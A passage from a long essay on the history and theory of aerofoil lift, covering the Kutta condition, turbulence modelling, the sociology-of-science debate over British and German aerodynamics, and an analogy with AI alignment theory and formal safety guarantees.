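A change of y in the sublayer's thickness tilts the outer air by about y/x and changes its pressure in proportion. This affects the sublayer noticeably when y/x is about as large as the square of the speed there, which gives

y ≈ 1/(x Re)

Together the two conditions give x ≈ Re^(−3/8) and y ≈ Re^(−5/8). The longer of the plates that Bairstow, Cave and Lang had studied was 2 centimetres long, at a Reynolds number of 40,000. For that plate, the region is about 0.4 millimetres long and the sublayer about 0.03 millimetres thick. The sudden acceleration of the air at the edge adds about 4 per cent to the friction that Blasius had calculated.

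In 1970 Susan Brown and Stewartson extended the analysis to a plate at a small incidence. With Kutta's circulation, the speed at a distance r from the trailing edge differs from that of the stream by an amount proportional to √r. Any other circulation adds a term proportional to 1/√r, which grows towards the edge. The sublayer can accommodate this term only if, at about Re^(−3/8) chords from the edge, the term is no larger than the first. The circulation can therefore differ from Kutta's value only by a fraction of about Re^(−3/8), which is roughly 2 per cent at a Reynolds number of 40,000 and shrinks as the Reynolds number rises.

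The Kutta condition can be derived from the viscous equations as an approximation, with an estimate of its error. This answers the question that British critics had asked about the condition. Friction prevents infinite speeds at the trailing edge whatever the circulation is, but the boundary layer can remain smooth there only if the circulation is close to Kutta's value.

But it does so only for steady, laminar (turbulence-free) flow past a thin wing with a sharp trailing edge at small incidence. The largest angle for which the analysis works is proportional to Re^(−1/16), where Re is the Reynolds number, so it falls by about a quarter when Re rises a hundredfold. Most of the boundary layer on a full-sized wing is turbulent, and every real trailing edge is slightly round. The analysis also doesn't prove that air starting from rest must settle into the steady flow it finds, which satisfies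 the equations only approximately.

### Lift from the viscous equations by computer

Computers eventually did much of what Bairstow had tried to do by hand. A simulation divides the air into small cells and calculates how the velocity and pressure in each one change over time. For a small, slow wing, it can solve the viscous equations numerically without further assumptions about the flow. When the simulated wing starts from rest, the starting vortex forms as it does in Prandtl's photographs of 1927, so the viscous equations do lead to it.

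A full-sized wing is much harder to simulate because of turbulence. The smallest eddies shrink relative to the wing roughly as Re^(−3/4), so in three dimensions the number of cells grows roughly as Re^(9/4). Increasing the chord from 2 centimetres to 2 metres at the same speed raises the Reynolds number a hundredfold and the number of cells about 30,000-fold. The simulation also needs shorter time steps.

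Engineers usually avoid this by calculating only the average flow. They write each component of the velocity as an average plus a fluctuation, v = v̄ + v′. The inertia term contains products of velocities, and the average of a product is

average of vᵢvⱼ = v̄ᵢv̄ⱼ + average of v′ᵢv′ⱼ

The last term represents momentum that the eddies transport. The averaged equations do not determine it, so a turbulence model has to supply it. Many models treat the eddies as an additional viscosity and calculate its size with constants fitted to experiments. Large-eddy simulation takes more computation because it follows the larger eddies directly and models only the smaller ones.

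These methods predict lift well while the air follows the surface of the wing. They are least reliable near the stall, where a small error in where the boundary layer separates can change the whole flow, so engineers still measure maximum lift in wind tunnels. The British had wanted a theory that covered stalling, and simulation now gives useful estimates of it. But Bairstow had also wanted to do without experiment, and calculations for full-sized wings still depend on constants fitted to experimental data.

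In *On the Origins and Relevance of the Equal Transit Time Fallacy*, Wild (2021) takes a view of circulation similar to Bairstow's. He considers it an effect rather than a cause. Circulation gives the correct lift, but in his view the viscous equations are needed to explain why a wing has circulation and why it has that particular amount. This is a fair criticism of the formula L = ρUΓ on its own, but less fair to Prandtl's full account, which explains the origin of the circulation through the boundary layer and the starting vortex. Engineers also need ideas such as these to see which of the millions of velocities produced by a simulation matter.

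Wild says that aerodynamics students still learn from the start to add circulation to an ideal flow, because this gives good approximations without a computer. Thin-aerofoil theory, which Taha traces to Kutta and Joukowski, helped American engineers design the centre lines of the NACA 6-series, a well-known family of wing sections.

Engineers also still use lifting-line theory for early design work. Solving Prandtl's equation for a rectangular wing took Betz most of a dissertation, but a computer now does it almost instantly, so a designer can compare hundreds of spans, tapers and twists before running one full simulation. The theory still fails for swept and very short wings, so engineers model these with a grid of vortices over the wing's surface instead of a single line, and calculate the downwash in much the same way as Prandtl did. For the final shape they rely on simulations and wind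 tunnels, which include the friction and high-speed effects that lifting-line theory leaves out.

### Can the viscous equations break down?

The British critics considered the viscous equations a complete description of air with friction. Yet mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow that obeys these equations in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer.

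On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that such a breakdown can happen, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). An internal AI system found the proof, and the company released a computer-checked version in the formal language Lean. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the proof concerns a fluid that a smooth external force sets in motion from rest. A vortex spirals inwards and stretches, and its core spins faster as it shrinks.

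The Clay Institute's wording allows an external force, so the proof settled the prize problem. Many mathematicians were more interested in the case without an external force. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that the main problem for the equations was not settled. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, three other mathematicians proved that the method used in the proof could never work without a specially designed force.

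On 20 November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, working with AI, released a 79-page argument that a smooth flow can break down even without a force. Tao describes the strategy as building an approximate solution numerically and then proving that an exact one lies close to it. The Lean version takes the numerical solution as given, and Faisal reported the next day that the two had not yet released that solution (*AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, 2026). As of December 2026, the prize problem is settled, because a smooth flow under a smooth force can break down. The result without a force will remain unconfirmed until experts can check the numerical solution.

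These results have little bearing on the lift of wings. The flows that break down have very special starting conditions or forces, and none includes a wing. The breakdown also depends on the third dimension, in which a vortex can stretch and spin faster. In two dimensions each parcel of an ideal fluid keeps its rotation, so a smooth flow stays smooth for all time, as *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (2026) explains.

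The results do weaken one of the critics' assumptions. No real fluid can reach an infinite speed, so the viscous equations must stop describing air before the speed becomes infinite. They cover a far wider range of flows than the ideal-fluid equations do, but they are also an approximation, and engineers who use either set need to know where it fails.

### The dispute over the Kutta condition

The Kutta condition does not determine the lift of a wing without a sharp trailing edge, which Taha considers a serious defect. In the simulations he cites, slightly rounding the trailing edge of a Joukowski section reduced its lift coefficient at 2° by about 30 per cent, from 0.22 to about 0.15. He also mentions experiments in which the shape of the trailing edge strongly affected the force needed to turn a flap, and long-standing doubts about using the condition for wings in unsteady motion.

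In 2022 Taha and his student Cody Gonzalez proposed a more general rule in the *Journal of Fluid Mechanics*. They based it on a principle of mechanics that Carl Friedrich Gauss published in the nineteenth century. UC Irvine's *Pursuit of ‘Useless’ Knowledge Leads to New Theory of Lift* presents the rule as the solution to a century-old puzzle.

Gauss compared the actual motion of a constrained object with the motion it would have if it were free. The weight of a pendulum would fall straight down if the string did not hold it. Of all the accelerations that the string allows, the actual one is as close as possible to free fall. For a set of particles with masses m, accelerations **a** and outside forces **F**, the actual accelerations minimise

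Z = ½ Σ m |**a** − **F**/m|²

Gonzalez and Taha treated air pressure like the pull of the string. In a fluid of constant density, the pressure keeps the air from piling up or passing through the wing. An ideal fluid has no friction, and they ignored gravity, so **F** is zero. In a steady flow the acceleration of the air is **u**·∇**u**, and the quantity to minimise becomes

S(Γ) = ½ρ ∫ |**u**·∇**u**|² d**x**

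over all the air round the wing. The velocity **u** is the flow without circulation plus Γ times a circulating one. The acceleration therefore contains terms up to Γ², and S contains terms up to Γ⁴. The theory selects the Γ for which S is smallest, and this works for a rounded edge as well as a sharp one.

For a sharp trailing edge, the result agrees with Kutta's. If air turns round a knife edge, its speed near the edge is proportional to 1/√r and its acceleration to 1/r², where r is the distance from the edge. The square of the acceleration is therefore proportional to 1/r⁴, which makes its integral infinite. Only Kutta's circulation avoids this. Taha concludes that friction plays a secondary role in the Kutta condition for steady flight, though he accepts that it may be necessary to start the circulation.

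David Peters of Washington University in St. Louis and Robert Ormiston, a retired US Army scientist, disagreed. In a November 2024 *AIAA Journal* paper, they applied Gauss's principle to the same problem and obtained the classical results. Peters said in WashU's *Just keep flying* that the principle is equivalent to Newton's laws, so it confirms what engineers already knew. He added, "We still want to get the Kutta condition from first principles". According to Taha, Peters and Ormiston also argued that the new theory's predictions jump as the shape of a wing changes, and that it gives paradoxical results for a wing flying backwards.

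In his reply of January 2026, Taha accuses Peters and Ormiston of confusing outside forces with forces of constraint. The distinction matters a great deal here. If pressure counts as an outside force, **a** equals **F**/m in every steady ideal flow, so Z is zero whatever the circulation and the principle can't select any value. Taha argues that pressure is a constraint force because it does no work on any motion **w** that keeps the density constant and does not pass through the wing:

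∫ ∇p · **w** d**x** = 0

Mathematicians who study fluids already treat pressure this way, and so do many simulation methods. Taha also says that the theory's predictions change continuously with the shape of the wing, and that the apparent jumps come from misapplying the theory.

Taha has the stronger argument about pressure, but it does not establish his rule for Γ. As *Gauss Principle in Incompressible Flow* (2025) points out, Gauss's principle compares only accelerations at a fixed instant, when the velocities, and therefore the circulation, are already given. For any steady ideal flow, the principle then correctly gives no change in velocity, whatever the value of Γ. The equivalence with Newton's laws that Taha relies on covers this use of the principle, but not the comparison of steady flows with different circulations. Taha himself calls the selection of the flow with the smallest Z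 the theory's central postulate.

One therefore has to test the postulate by its predictions, especially those for rounded edges. The simulated 30 per cent loss of lift is good evidence that the Kutta condition can fail at such edges. It is weaker evidence for the new rule, because friction near a rounded edge can also reduce lift, and the ideal-fluid version of the theory omits friction.

Kutta already knew of the problem posed by a wing flying backwards. Reversing a steady ideal flow does not change S, so the variational theory gives smooth flow at a sharp edge even when that edge faces the oncoming air. Taha replies that this case lies outside the range of any theory of steady, irrotational flow, including Kutta's. An engineer can reasonably accept that limit, but it means the theory cannot determine whether the flow is smooth at the front or the rear edge. In real air, friction determines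 this.

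## How historians explain the difference between the British and the Germans

The calculation that connects Kutta's rule to the viscous equations dates from 1970, so neither Prandtl's group nor the British had it when the Germans adopted the circulation theory. Both sides knew that air has friction, and by 1923 even Bairstow admitted that the theory gave good numerical results. Historians therefore have to explain why the same theory satisfied the German experts but not the British.

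### Two traditions

The British knew about the German work, so Bloor rules out the explanation that the Germans simply happened to think of something the British had not. In his project summary for the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, he concludes that something systematic about the two groups must explain why they differed. Cambridge-trained mathematical physicists dominated British aerodynamics, while the German experts were mathematically sophisticated engineers from the technical colleges.

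On this account, the two groups judged theories by different standards. The Cambridge men wanted to derive the behaviour of a wing from laws they believed to be true. The circulation theory did not meet that standard, because the circulation could never have started in an ideal fluid. Specialists in technical mechanics wanted a theory that an engineer could calculate with and correct by experiment.

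Andrew Warwick's *Masters of Theory* (2003) makes it plausible that training could have this effect. It describes how Cambridge students spent years with private coaches, solving difficult problems on paper under time pressure. The students came to share techniques and a sense of what a solution looks like, and Warwick uses this to explain how Cambridge mathematicians read Einstein's early papers. This is a close parallel, since it also concerns the reception of a foreign theory in Cambridge.

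On the German side, Eckert shows that Prandtl worried little about mathematical completeness. In 1904 Prandtl told a congress of mathematicians how the speed varies across a boundary layer and gave an approximate formula for the resistance of a plate, both without proof. He illustrated the talk with photographs from a water channel he had built. His notes suggest that he mainly wanted a qualitative understanding of how a flow separates from a surface, and he left the mathematical details to his student Blasius.

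Bloor argued that if a "scientific culture" is just a set of preferences, it is close to a truism to say that two groups preferred different theories because their cultures differed. He therefore looked for what kept each tradition going, including its members' aims, the institutions that rewarded them and what the wider society expected of them.

Bloor (2016) develops a related idea in *The Pendulum as a Social Institution*, a later essay on the historian Thomas Kuhn. Textbooks often print a theory's predictions beside the measurements, and the two columns never match exactly. Kuhn thought that students mainly learn from such a table how close a match their profession accepts. Bloor adds real examples, including a 1932 table of the angles at which various wing sections stop lifting. There are others in the aerofoil dispute. Kutta was content when Lilienthal's measured lift came to 80 or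 90 per cent of the lift he had calculated, while Bairstow dwelt on the large error in the resistance of Fuhrmann's airships. But standards of agreement can't explain the dispute of the 1920s, because by then the critics accepted the numbers and still rejected the reasoning.

Rayleigh's theory is harder to reconcile with the contrast between the two traditions. It also used an ideal fluid, and British specialists worked on it for years, so they can't have objected to false premises as such, at least not before the war. Bairstow seems to have demanded a theory with friction more because Rayleigh's approach had failed than because Cambridge had always required one.

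### The rule of symmetry

Bloor, Barry Barnes and Steven Shapin developed the Strong Programme, an approach to the sociology of science, at Edinburgh in the 1970s. Its best-known rule, symmetry, requires historians to use the same kinds of cause to explain true and false beliefs, or successes and failures.

Bloor asks the same questions about both groups. If Cambridge training helps to explain why Taylor was dissatisfied with the circulation theory in 1914, then engineering training should help to explain why Prandtl was satisfied with it. The German attitude needs explaining because it was also odd. Prandtl's group had to be comfortable with a theory that predicts no drag at all for an infinite wing. An asymmetrical history might instead say that the Germans accepted the theory because it was correct and the British rejected it out of snobbery. *Flying* comes close to this when it describes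 the British as paralysed by "mathematical purism".

The historian Eric Schatzberg's review, *Why airplanes fly* (2013), centres on Bloor's refusal to explain the British "failure" (Schatzberg's quotation marks) by social factors while leaving the German success unexplained. Schatzberg thought Bloor's account gave penetrating insights into how people reason when applying mathematics to technology.

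### Nine people in the dispute

If training shaped opinion, it should show in individual careers. The table lists six British specialists and three Germans.

| Person | Training | Main employers | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taylor | Cambridge, mathematics and physics | Cambridge; Farnborough in the war | Critic in 1914; linked circulation to lift in real air in 1924 |
| Lamb | Cambridge, mathematics | Manchester until 1920 | Trusted the viscous equations; backed the circulation measurements in 1925 |
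| Bairstow | Royal College of Science, London | National Physical Laboratory; Imperial College | Leading critic |
| Levy | Edinburgh, then Göttingen; mathematics and physics | National Physical Laboratory; Imperial College | Expected the answer from a theory with friction |
| Southwell | Cambridge, engineering | National Physical Laboratory; Cambridge; Oxford | Still wanted a derivation in 1925 |
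| Glauert | Cambridge, mathematics | Farnborough | Main British advocate |
| Prandtl | Munich technical college, engineering | Hanover; Göttingen | Led the German work |
| Kutta | Breslau and Munich universities, mathematics | Technical colleges, mainly Munich and Stuttgart | Calculated lift from circulation |
| Betz | Berlin technical college, shipbuilding | Göttingen | Tested and extended the theory |

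These people's degrees are a poor guide to their final opinions of the theory. The most persistent critic had studied in London, and the main advocate had studied at Cambridge. Levy had even studied at Göttingen before the war. Among the Germans, Kutta was a university mathematician who had spent a year in Cambridge. The three British specialists who had studied mathematics at Cambridge had all helped advance the theory by 1925.

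Their employers are a better guide to their views on the theory. Bairstow, Levy and Southwell, who resisted it longest, had all worked at the National Physical Laboratory. Glauert spent his career at Farnborough, and Taylor worked there during the war. But nine people are too few to prove much, and the laboratory's staff were not united. Bryant, Williams, Fage and Nixon also worked there, and their measurements did much to support the theory.

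Bloor's thesis is about groups, so single exceptions do not refute it. He wrote that Cambridge men "heavily dominated" British aerodynamics, not that they were the only people in it, and he was interested in what their institutions encouraged. A man from London, such as Bairstow, could take up the Cambridge standard by working among people who held it. Bairstow spent his early career in a laboratory whose director, Glazebrook, came from Cambridge, and he advised a committee under Rayleigh. Takehiko Hashimoto, a historian of aeronautics, has called Bairstow a "scientific middleman". Bairstow had made his name by supplying wind-tunnel numbers for G. H. Bryan's mathematical theory of aeroplane stability. That theory started from the general equations of motion and used experiment only for the constants, so it would be natural for him to expect a theory of lift to do the same.

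The same explanation can apply to Glauert, because at Farnborough he worked close to the people who built and flew aeroplanes. He also had a German father, as Starr mentions in his review of Bloor's book.

These answers are reasonable, but they risk making the thesis impossible to refute. If a historian classes Bairstow as a Cambridge man and Glauert as an engineer because of how they thought, the traditions are defined by the opinions they are supposed to explain. The explanation works only if historians assign people to traditions on other grounds, such as where they worked or their earlier research. Hashimoto's account of Bairstow meets this condition, because the work on stability came before the quarrel about circulation.

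Opinions also changed without any change in training. In January 1930 Bairstow advised the Royal Society to publish a paper on how rotation affects the lift of a Joukowski aerofoil (*Referee's report by Leonard Bairstow*, 1930). This shows that he no longer thought such work unfit for the Society's *Proceedings*, though he could have recommended the paper without believing its premises.

Cambridge was also more varied than a contrast with German engineers suggests. A lecture on wartime aircraft design, printed in the University of Southampton's *Waterloo, warfare and wind tunnels* (2015), describes how Bertram Hopkinson, the Cambridge engineering professor, taught his students design and assembly and sent them to airfields in the summer. Harris Booth, a Cambridge engineering graduate, calculated the stresses in aeroplane structures at the National Physical Laboratory, and the manufacturer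 Richard Fairey relied on his published results. The lecturer thought British universities taught a better mixture of pure and applied science than most German technical colleges, which he considered narrow. So Bloor's contrast fits the small group who argued about the theory of lift much better than it fits British aeronautics as a whole.

### War, prejudice and plain error

Other explanations for the delay do not depend on training. *Flying* emphasises the war, which cut the British off from German publications until after 1918. The war accounts for part of the delay, as does Prandtl's late publication of his theory of the finite wing. It explains why the British did not know the later theory between about 1914 and 1920, but not their lack of interest before the war or their objections after it. Kutta's longer papers had come out in 1910 and 1911, and Bairstow was still objecting to the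 theory in 1923, two years after Farnborough made contact with Göttingen.

Before the war, laboratories in different countries could settle a disagreement quickly. In 1912 Prandtl's group measured a much higher drag on spheres than Gustave Eiffel had found in Paris. According to Eckert, they first assumed that Eiffel had left out a factor of 2. Eiffel repeated his tests and found that the drag coefficient falls suddenly above a certain speed. Göttingen confirmed this, and Prandtl explained it with his boundary layer theory. Once the layer becomes turbulent, the flow follows the sphere further round and leaves a narrower wake. In 1914 he fixed a thin wire round a sphere to make the layer turbulent, and smoke showed the wake shrinking. The Göttingen group had also begun by doubting a foreign result that conflicted with their own. They accepted it within two years, but their disagreement was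 about a number that both laboratories could measure.

Anti-German feeling is a poor explanation for the British choice between the two theories, because the one the British preferred came from two Germans, Helmholtz and Kirchhoff. Haldane, who created the Advisory Committee, had also studied at Göttingen. Anti-German feeling did exist, however. Bloor used the phrase "We Have Nothing to Learn from the Hun" in the title of his chapter on how the British came to realise what the Germans had done. In his opening chapter he describes the spy stories of the years before the war, when an aviation journal claimed that the Scottish estate where Dunne tested his aeroplane was "buzzing with Teutons". Such prejudice could easily have slowed the exchange of ideas during and just after the war.

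Lanchester's strange vocabulary may have put off some early British readers, but Kutta and Prandtl wrote in the ordinary language of hydrodynamics and still failed to persuade the critics. Starr puts more of the blame on Rayleigh, whose theory he thinks misled Cambridge, and on the close links between Cambridge, the Committee and the National Physical Laboratory. This helps to explain why Farnborough took up the theory first. Farnborough worked more with full-sized aeroplanes, and Glauert was there to translate the theory into British practice.

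Some of the resistance came from mistakes about physics, such as Bairstow's belief that circulation would cause drag in an ideal fluid. Starr nevertheless thinks the Committee had good reason to reject a theory that left out viscosity. A follower of Bloor would add that historians still have to explain why nobody around Bairstow corrected him. At Göttingen, anyone who had attended Prandtl's seminar could have done so.

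These explanations are all compatible with Bloor's. The war and the late publication explain the gap in the middle of the period, and the difference between the laboratories explains who changed first. Bloor's two standards are most useful for explaining the years after 1921, when the British had the papers, the formulas and much of the evidence, but some still said that nobody knew why a wing lifts.

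### Norris and the realist objection

The philosopher Christopher Norris disputed Bloor's method in *What Strong Sociologists can Learn from Critical Realism* (2014). He called Bloor's book the "crowning statement" of four decades of work on the Strong Programme and admired its wealth of material. He also used it as a test case for the objections of critical realism, which holds that the world has a structure independent of what anyone believes and that science can discover it. A realist would say that the circulation theory succeeded because air really does circulate round a wing, and a history that treats success and failure alike seems to leave that out.

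Bloor (2014), in *Reply to Christopher Norris*, answered that Norris had misread the symmetry rule. He wrote that symmetry does not mean "parity of esteem", as if every theory were equally good, and that his sociology is realist in some senses of the word. He had told Briatte (2007), in *Interview with David Bloor*, that the rule requires "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs and assumes that one can tell them apart. Bloor calls himself a relativist, by which he means that no scientific knowledge is absolute. Theories get some things right to a certain approximation, and they all break down somewhere. The circulation theory fits this description well because it predicts lift accurately at small angles but is useless for predicting the stall.

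Norris also criticised the sociologist Harry Collins, who replied in the same journal. Norris had repeated Richard Dawkins's argument that there are no relativists at 30,000 feet, because every passenger trusts the science that keeps the aeroplane up. Collins (2014), in *Symmetry, Forced Asymmetry, Direct Apprehension and Elective Modernism*, thought that this confused the fact of flight with theories of flight. Passengers can tell that an aeroplane is flying, but they know about the theories only from other people. Anyone who explains a belief by its truth alone would have to show that the believers could more or less see that it was true. Britain before 1926 is a good example for Collins, because thousands of pilots trusted their lives to wings while the country's leading experts disagreed about why wings produced lift.

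Bloor and Collins disagree about the role of nature. Collins advises sociologists to work as though the natural world had no effect on what people believe about it. Bloor told Briatte that reading the Strong Programme this way would be "completely indefensible". Bloor's version of symmetry allows historians to mention wind tunnel results, as long as they also ask why a particular group found them convincing.

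If Bryant and Williams had found no circulation round their model, the critics would have had an excellent reason to go on resisting the theory. The circulation they measured agreed with the lift because the air did move that way, so any explanation of why the dispute ended in the Germans' favour has to include the behaviour of air. But the air had behaved in the same way in 1910, so the explanation of why the dispute ended in about 1926 depends on the people, their standards and the war. Norris is right that the truth of the theory helps to explain the outcome, but this is an objection to Collins's working rule more than to Bloor's own position.

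The philosopher Karyn Freedman (2005) raised a subtler problem, arguing that symmetry fails to separate beliefs formed by following good norms of reasoning from beliefs formed by ignoring them. Taylor, for example, changed his view after working out what happens in a wake. Someone who rejected the theory because it was German would have had a very different kind of cause for his belief. A history that only called both causes "social" would miss the difference. Bloor's book mostly avoids this problem, because the norms of the two groups are his main subject and he follows their arguments in technical detail.

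Reviewers liked the history more consistently than the philosophy. Daniela Helbig, quoted on the publisher's page for Bloor's book, called the book one of the most convincing cases for the social character of knowledge since *Leviathan and the Air-Pump*, a study of a seventeenth-century quarrel over vacuum experiments. Anderson praised its mixture of science, history, philosophy and sociology. Starr called it brilliant but thought its philosophical ending "perhaps a chapter too far". In a line from that chapter quoted by Johnson, Bloor writes that "the enigma of the aerofoil is the enigma of all knowledge", meaning that people everywhere get reliable results by mixing truths with known falsehoods. This goes further than his evidence, because Prandtl had already used the boundary layer to explain why this particular falsehood worked.

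### Did the delay harm British aircraft?

It is hard to find any wartime damage to British aviation from the lack of a better theory of lift. The Southampton lecturer credits the British victory in the air in 1917 and 1918 to the quantity and quality of their aircraft. By the Armistice, about 300,000 workers were building 2,688 aircraft a month. One of the best fighters, the SE5a, came from Farnborough, where the designers quickly fixed the faults that pilots and engineers had complained about in the first version. Manufacturers worked from wind tunnel results, stress calculations and reports from the front. In the lecturer's view, the great handicap until early 1918 was a shortage of reliable, powerful engines, which a better theory of lift would not have solved.

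Starr does criticize the wings used outside Germany, where designers kept to thin, concave sections throughout the war. He considers these inefficient both structurally and aerodynamically. A spar twice as deep can resist the same bending load with half the force in its upper and lower members, so a thick wing needs fewer of the external wires that cause drag. German designers exploited this in fighters such as the Fokker D.VII. But the circulation theory contributed little to this, since it could not predict a section's drag or stalling angle. Designers had to learn the merits of thick wings from experiment, and tests of small models at low speeds had made thin sections look better than they were.

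Prandtl's formula for induced drag could have helped more, and a rough calculation shows how much. The calculation assumes a biplane about the size of the SE5a, weighing 8,600 newtons, with a span of 8.1 metres, a 200-horsepower engine and a top speed of 60 metres per second. If the propeller turns three-quarters of the engine's power into useful work, the total drag at top speed is about 1,870 newtons. Induced drag accounts for roughly 120 newtons of this, allowing for the advantage of two wings. The table shows what a designer would gain by lengthening the wings by a tenth, if this added no weight or friction.

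| Speed | Total drag | Induced drag | Saving from 10% more span |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 m/s (top speed) | 1,870 N | 120 N | about 1% of the total |
| 30 m/s (climbing) | 930 N | 490 N | about 9% of the total |

The theory would have made almost no difference to such a fighter's speed, but it could have improved its climb, which mattered a lot in combat. Designers already knew from experience that aircraft with longer wings climb better, so the formula would mainly have saved them some trial and error.

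The British interest in stalling also had practical uses. At Farnborough, Frederick Lindemann deliberately put unstable aeroplanes into spins, which begin when a wing stalls, and his reports went quickly to the manufacturers. Soon after the war, Frederick Handley Page, a British manufacturer, and Gustav Lachmann in Germany independently developed the slotted wing, in which a gap near the front edge lets air through to the upper surface and delays the stall. Handley Page relied on experiment to delay stalling, which Prandtl's wing theory did not cover.

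If the delay did harm, it mostly harmed research. Before Glauert's corrections, experimenters spent time on aspect-ratio tests that the tunnel walls distorted, and Bairstow's collaborators spent years on calculations that no designer could use. The clearest missed opportunity was in the study of drag. In 1929 the Cambridge professor Melvill Jones compared the aeroplanes of the day with an imaginary streamlined one, whose only drag came from skin friction and the trailing vortices. The real ones needed far more power, mainly because of their struts, wires, undercarriages and badly shaped bodies. Jones needed Prandtl's formula for this comparison, so someone might have made it sooner if the theory had been accepted earlier. But most British engineers were still building wire-braced biplanes in 1929, although Glauert had been explaining the formula to them for years.

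## What the case says about rigour and usability in AI alignment theory

AI safety researchers face a choice much like the one between Bairstow's programme and Glauert's. They can improve methods that already help somewhat, or they can hold out for a theory that explains why a method should work. Both approaches have supporters in alignment theory, which tries to show how the makers of an AI system can get it to pursue what they intend. Nobody seems to have applied the aerofoil dispute to alignment in print before.

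Writers on alignment have used other episodes from the history of flight. A reader's comment on the essay *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* mentions an analogy with the Wright brothers, in which their rivals fitted engines before they had reliable steering, and crashed. The commenter calls this version of history very revisionist. A better-known example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), set in a fictional world whose engineers have built aircraft and simple rockets by trial and error, without Newton's laws or calculus. The engineers want to reach the Moon, but nobody yet understands trajectories, so a few mathematicians are studying how a cannonball could circle the Earth.

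The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, makes the same comparison in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*. The paper separates getting a rocket to the right destination from getting it safely off the ground. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* accepts that Newton's mechanics would help, but adds that a Moon mission has many other problems, some at least as hard.

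Readers of the rocket story know in advance that Newton was right. In the dispute over lift, people had to decide how far to trust a theory before they knew how it would turn out. People who work on alignment have to do the same.

### Theories of idealised agents

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect learner. AIXI sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. Since it does not know which environment it is in, it considers every computer program q that could have produced its observations so far, and gives each one the weight

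2^(−ℓ(q))

where ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits. A program that is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under these weights, assuming that it will also choose in the best way at every later step.

Under some assumptions, AIXI provably does reasonably well in any computable environment, but no computer can run it. AIXI also stands outside its environment, like someone playing a video game, whereas a real AI system is part of the world it acts on. Such a system is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold a complete model of it. It is also made of parts that it or someone else can change.

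Demski and Garrabrant show that reasoning can go badly wrong when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. Their agent can take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill, and wants as much money as possible. It has access to its own program and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. It takes the five if it finds a proof that the five pays more, and otherwise takes the ten.

Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0". If a proof of P exists, the agent finds it and takes the five, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the ten and logicians count "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. A proof of P would therefore make P true. By a theorem of Martin Löb, if one can prove that a proof of a sentence would make it true, one can prove the sentence itself. So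 a proof of P does exist, and an agent that searches for long enough takes the five.

This resembles d'Alembert's paradox, in that correct reasoning leads to an absurd result. People pick up ten-dollar bills without difficulty, so the formal model must lack something important. Kutta supplied what the ideal fluid lacked by adding one rule, and his theory then gave a lift that others could measure. The theory of agents has not reached that point. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that the most direct way to make AIXI part of its world would fail, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out to analyse that failure formally.

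MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*, the conclusion of the series, raises a general worry that today's basic concepts of agency do not carry over to realistic systems, and that developers who build powerful systems with confused concepts will be in a bad position. It mostly avoids linking the series' puzzles directly to particular failures of AI systems, and usable numbers were never the immediate aim.

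### Proofs of safety

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want developers of dangerous systems to provide quantitative guarantees. Their proposal combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, with a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then uses the world model to check that the system meets the specification.

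They argue that tests alone can't provide such a guarantee. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Even a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. If a driverless car covers a million miles without trouble, they write, it probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that fails exactly that often would have a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without a failure. Ruling out that failure rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3 million failure-free miles, and the result may no longer hold if other drivers change their behaviour.

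Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before a deeper theoretical understanding brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. This is a good argument for theory, but not specifically for proof. Bridge designers calculate with simplified models and add a margin of safety, which is closer to Prandtl's approach than to Bairstow's. Andrew Dickson similarly argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such models give estimates, not guarantees.

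Dickson's main example is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to guarantee that software bugs would not make the computer fail. The guarantee did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave a failure rate of about 40 per cent. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that adding a world model does not solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world.

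*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, argues that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. A proof can rely on this vague prediction as long as the temperature does stay below 50.

The circulation theory shows that the direction of a model's error matters. In Betz's tests the calculated lift was always too high, slightly at normal angles and much more past the stall. An engineer could therefore use the calculated lift as a cautious estimate of the load on a wing in steady flight, but not to make sure that an aeroplane would stay in the air.

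Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple formula for how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof of safety over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The table gives some values.

| Chance of model error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
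| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

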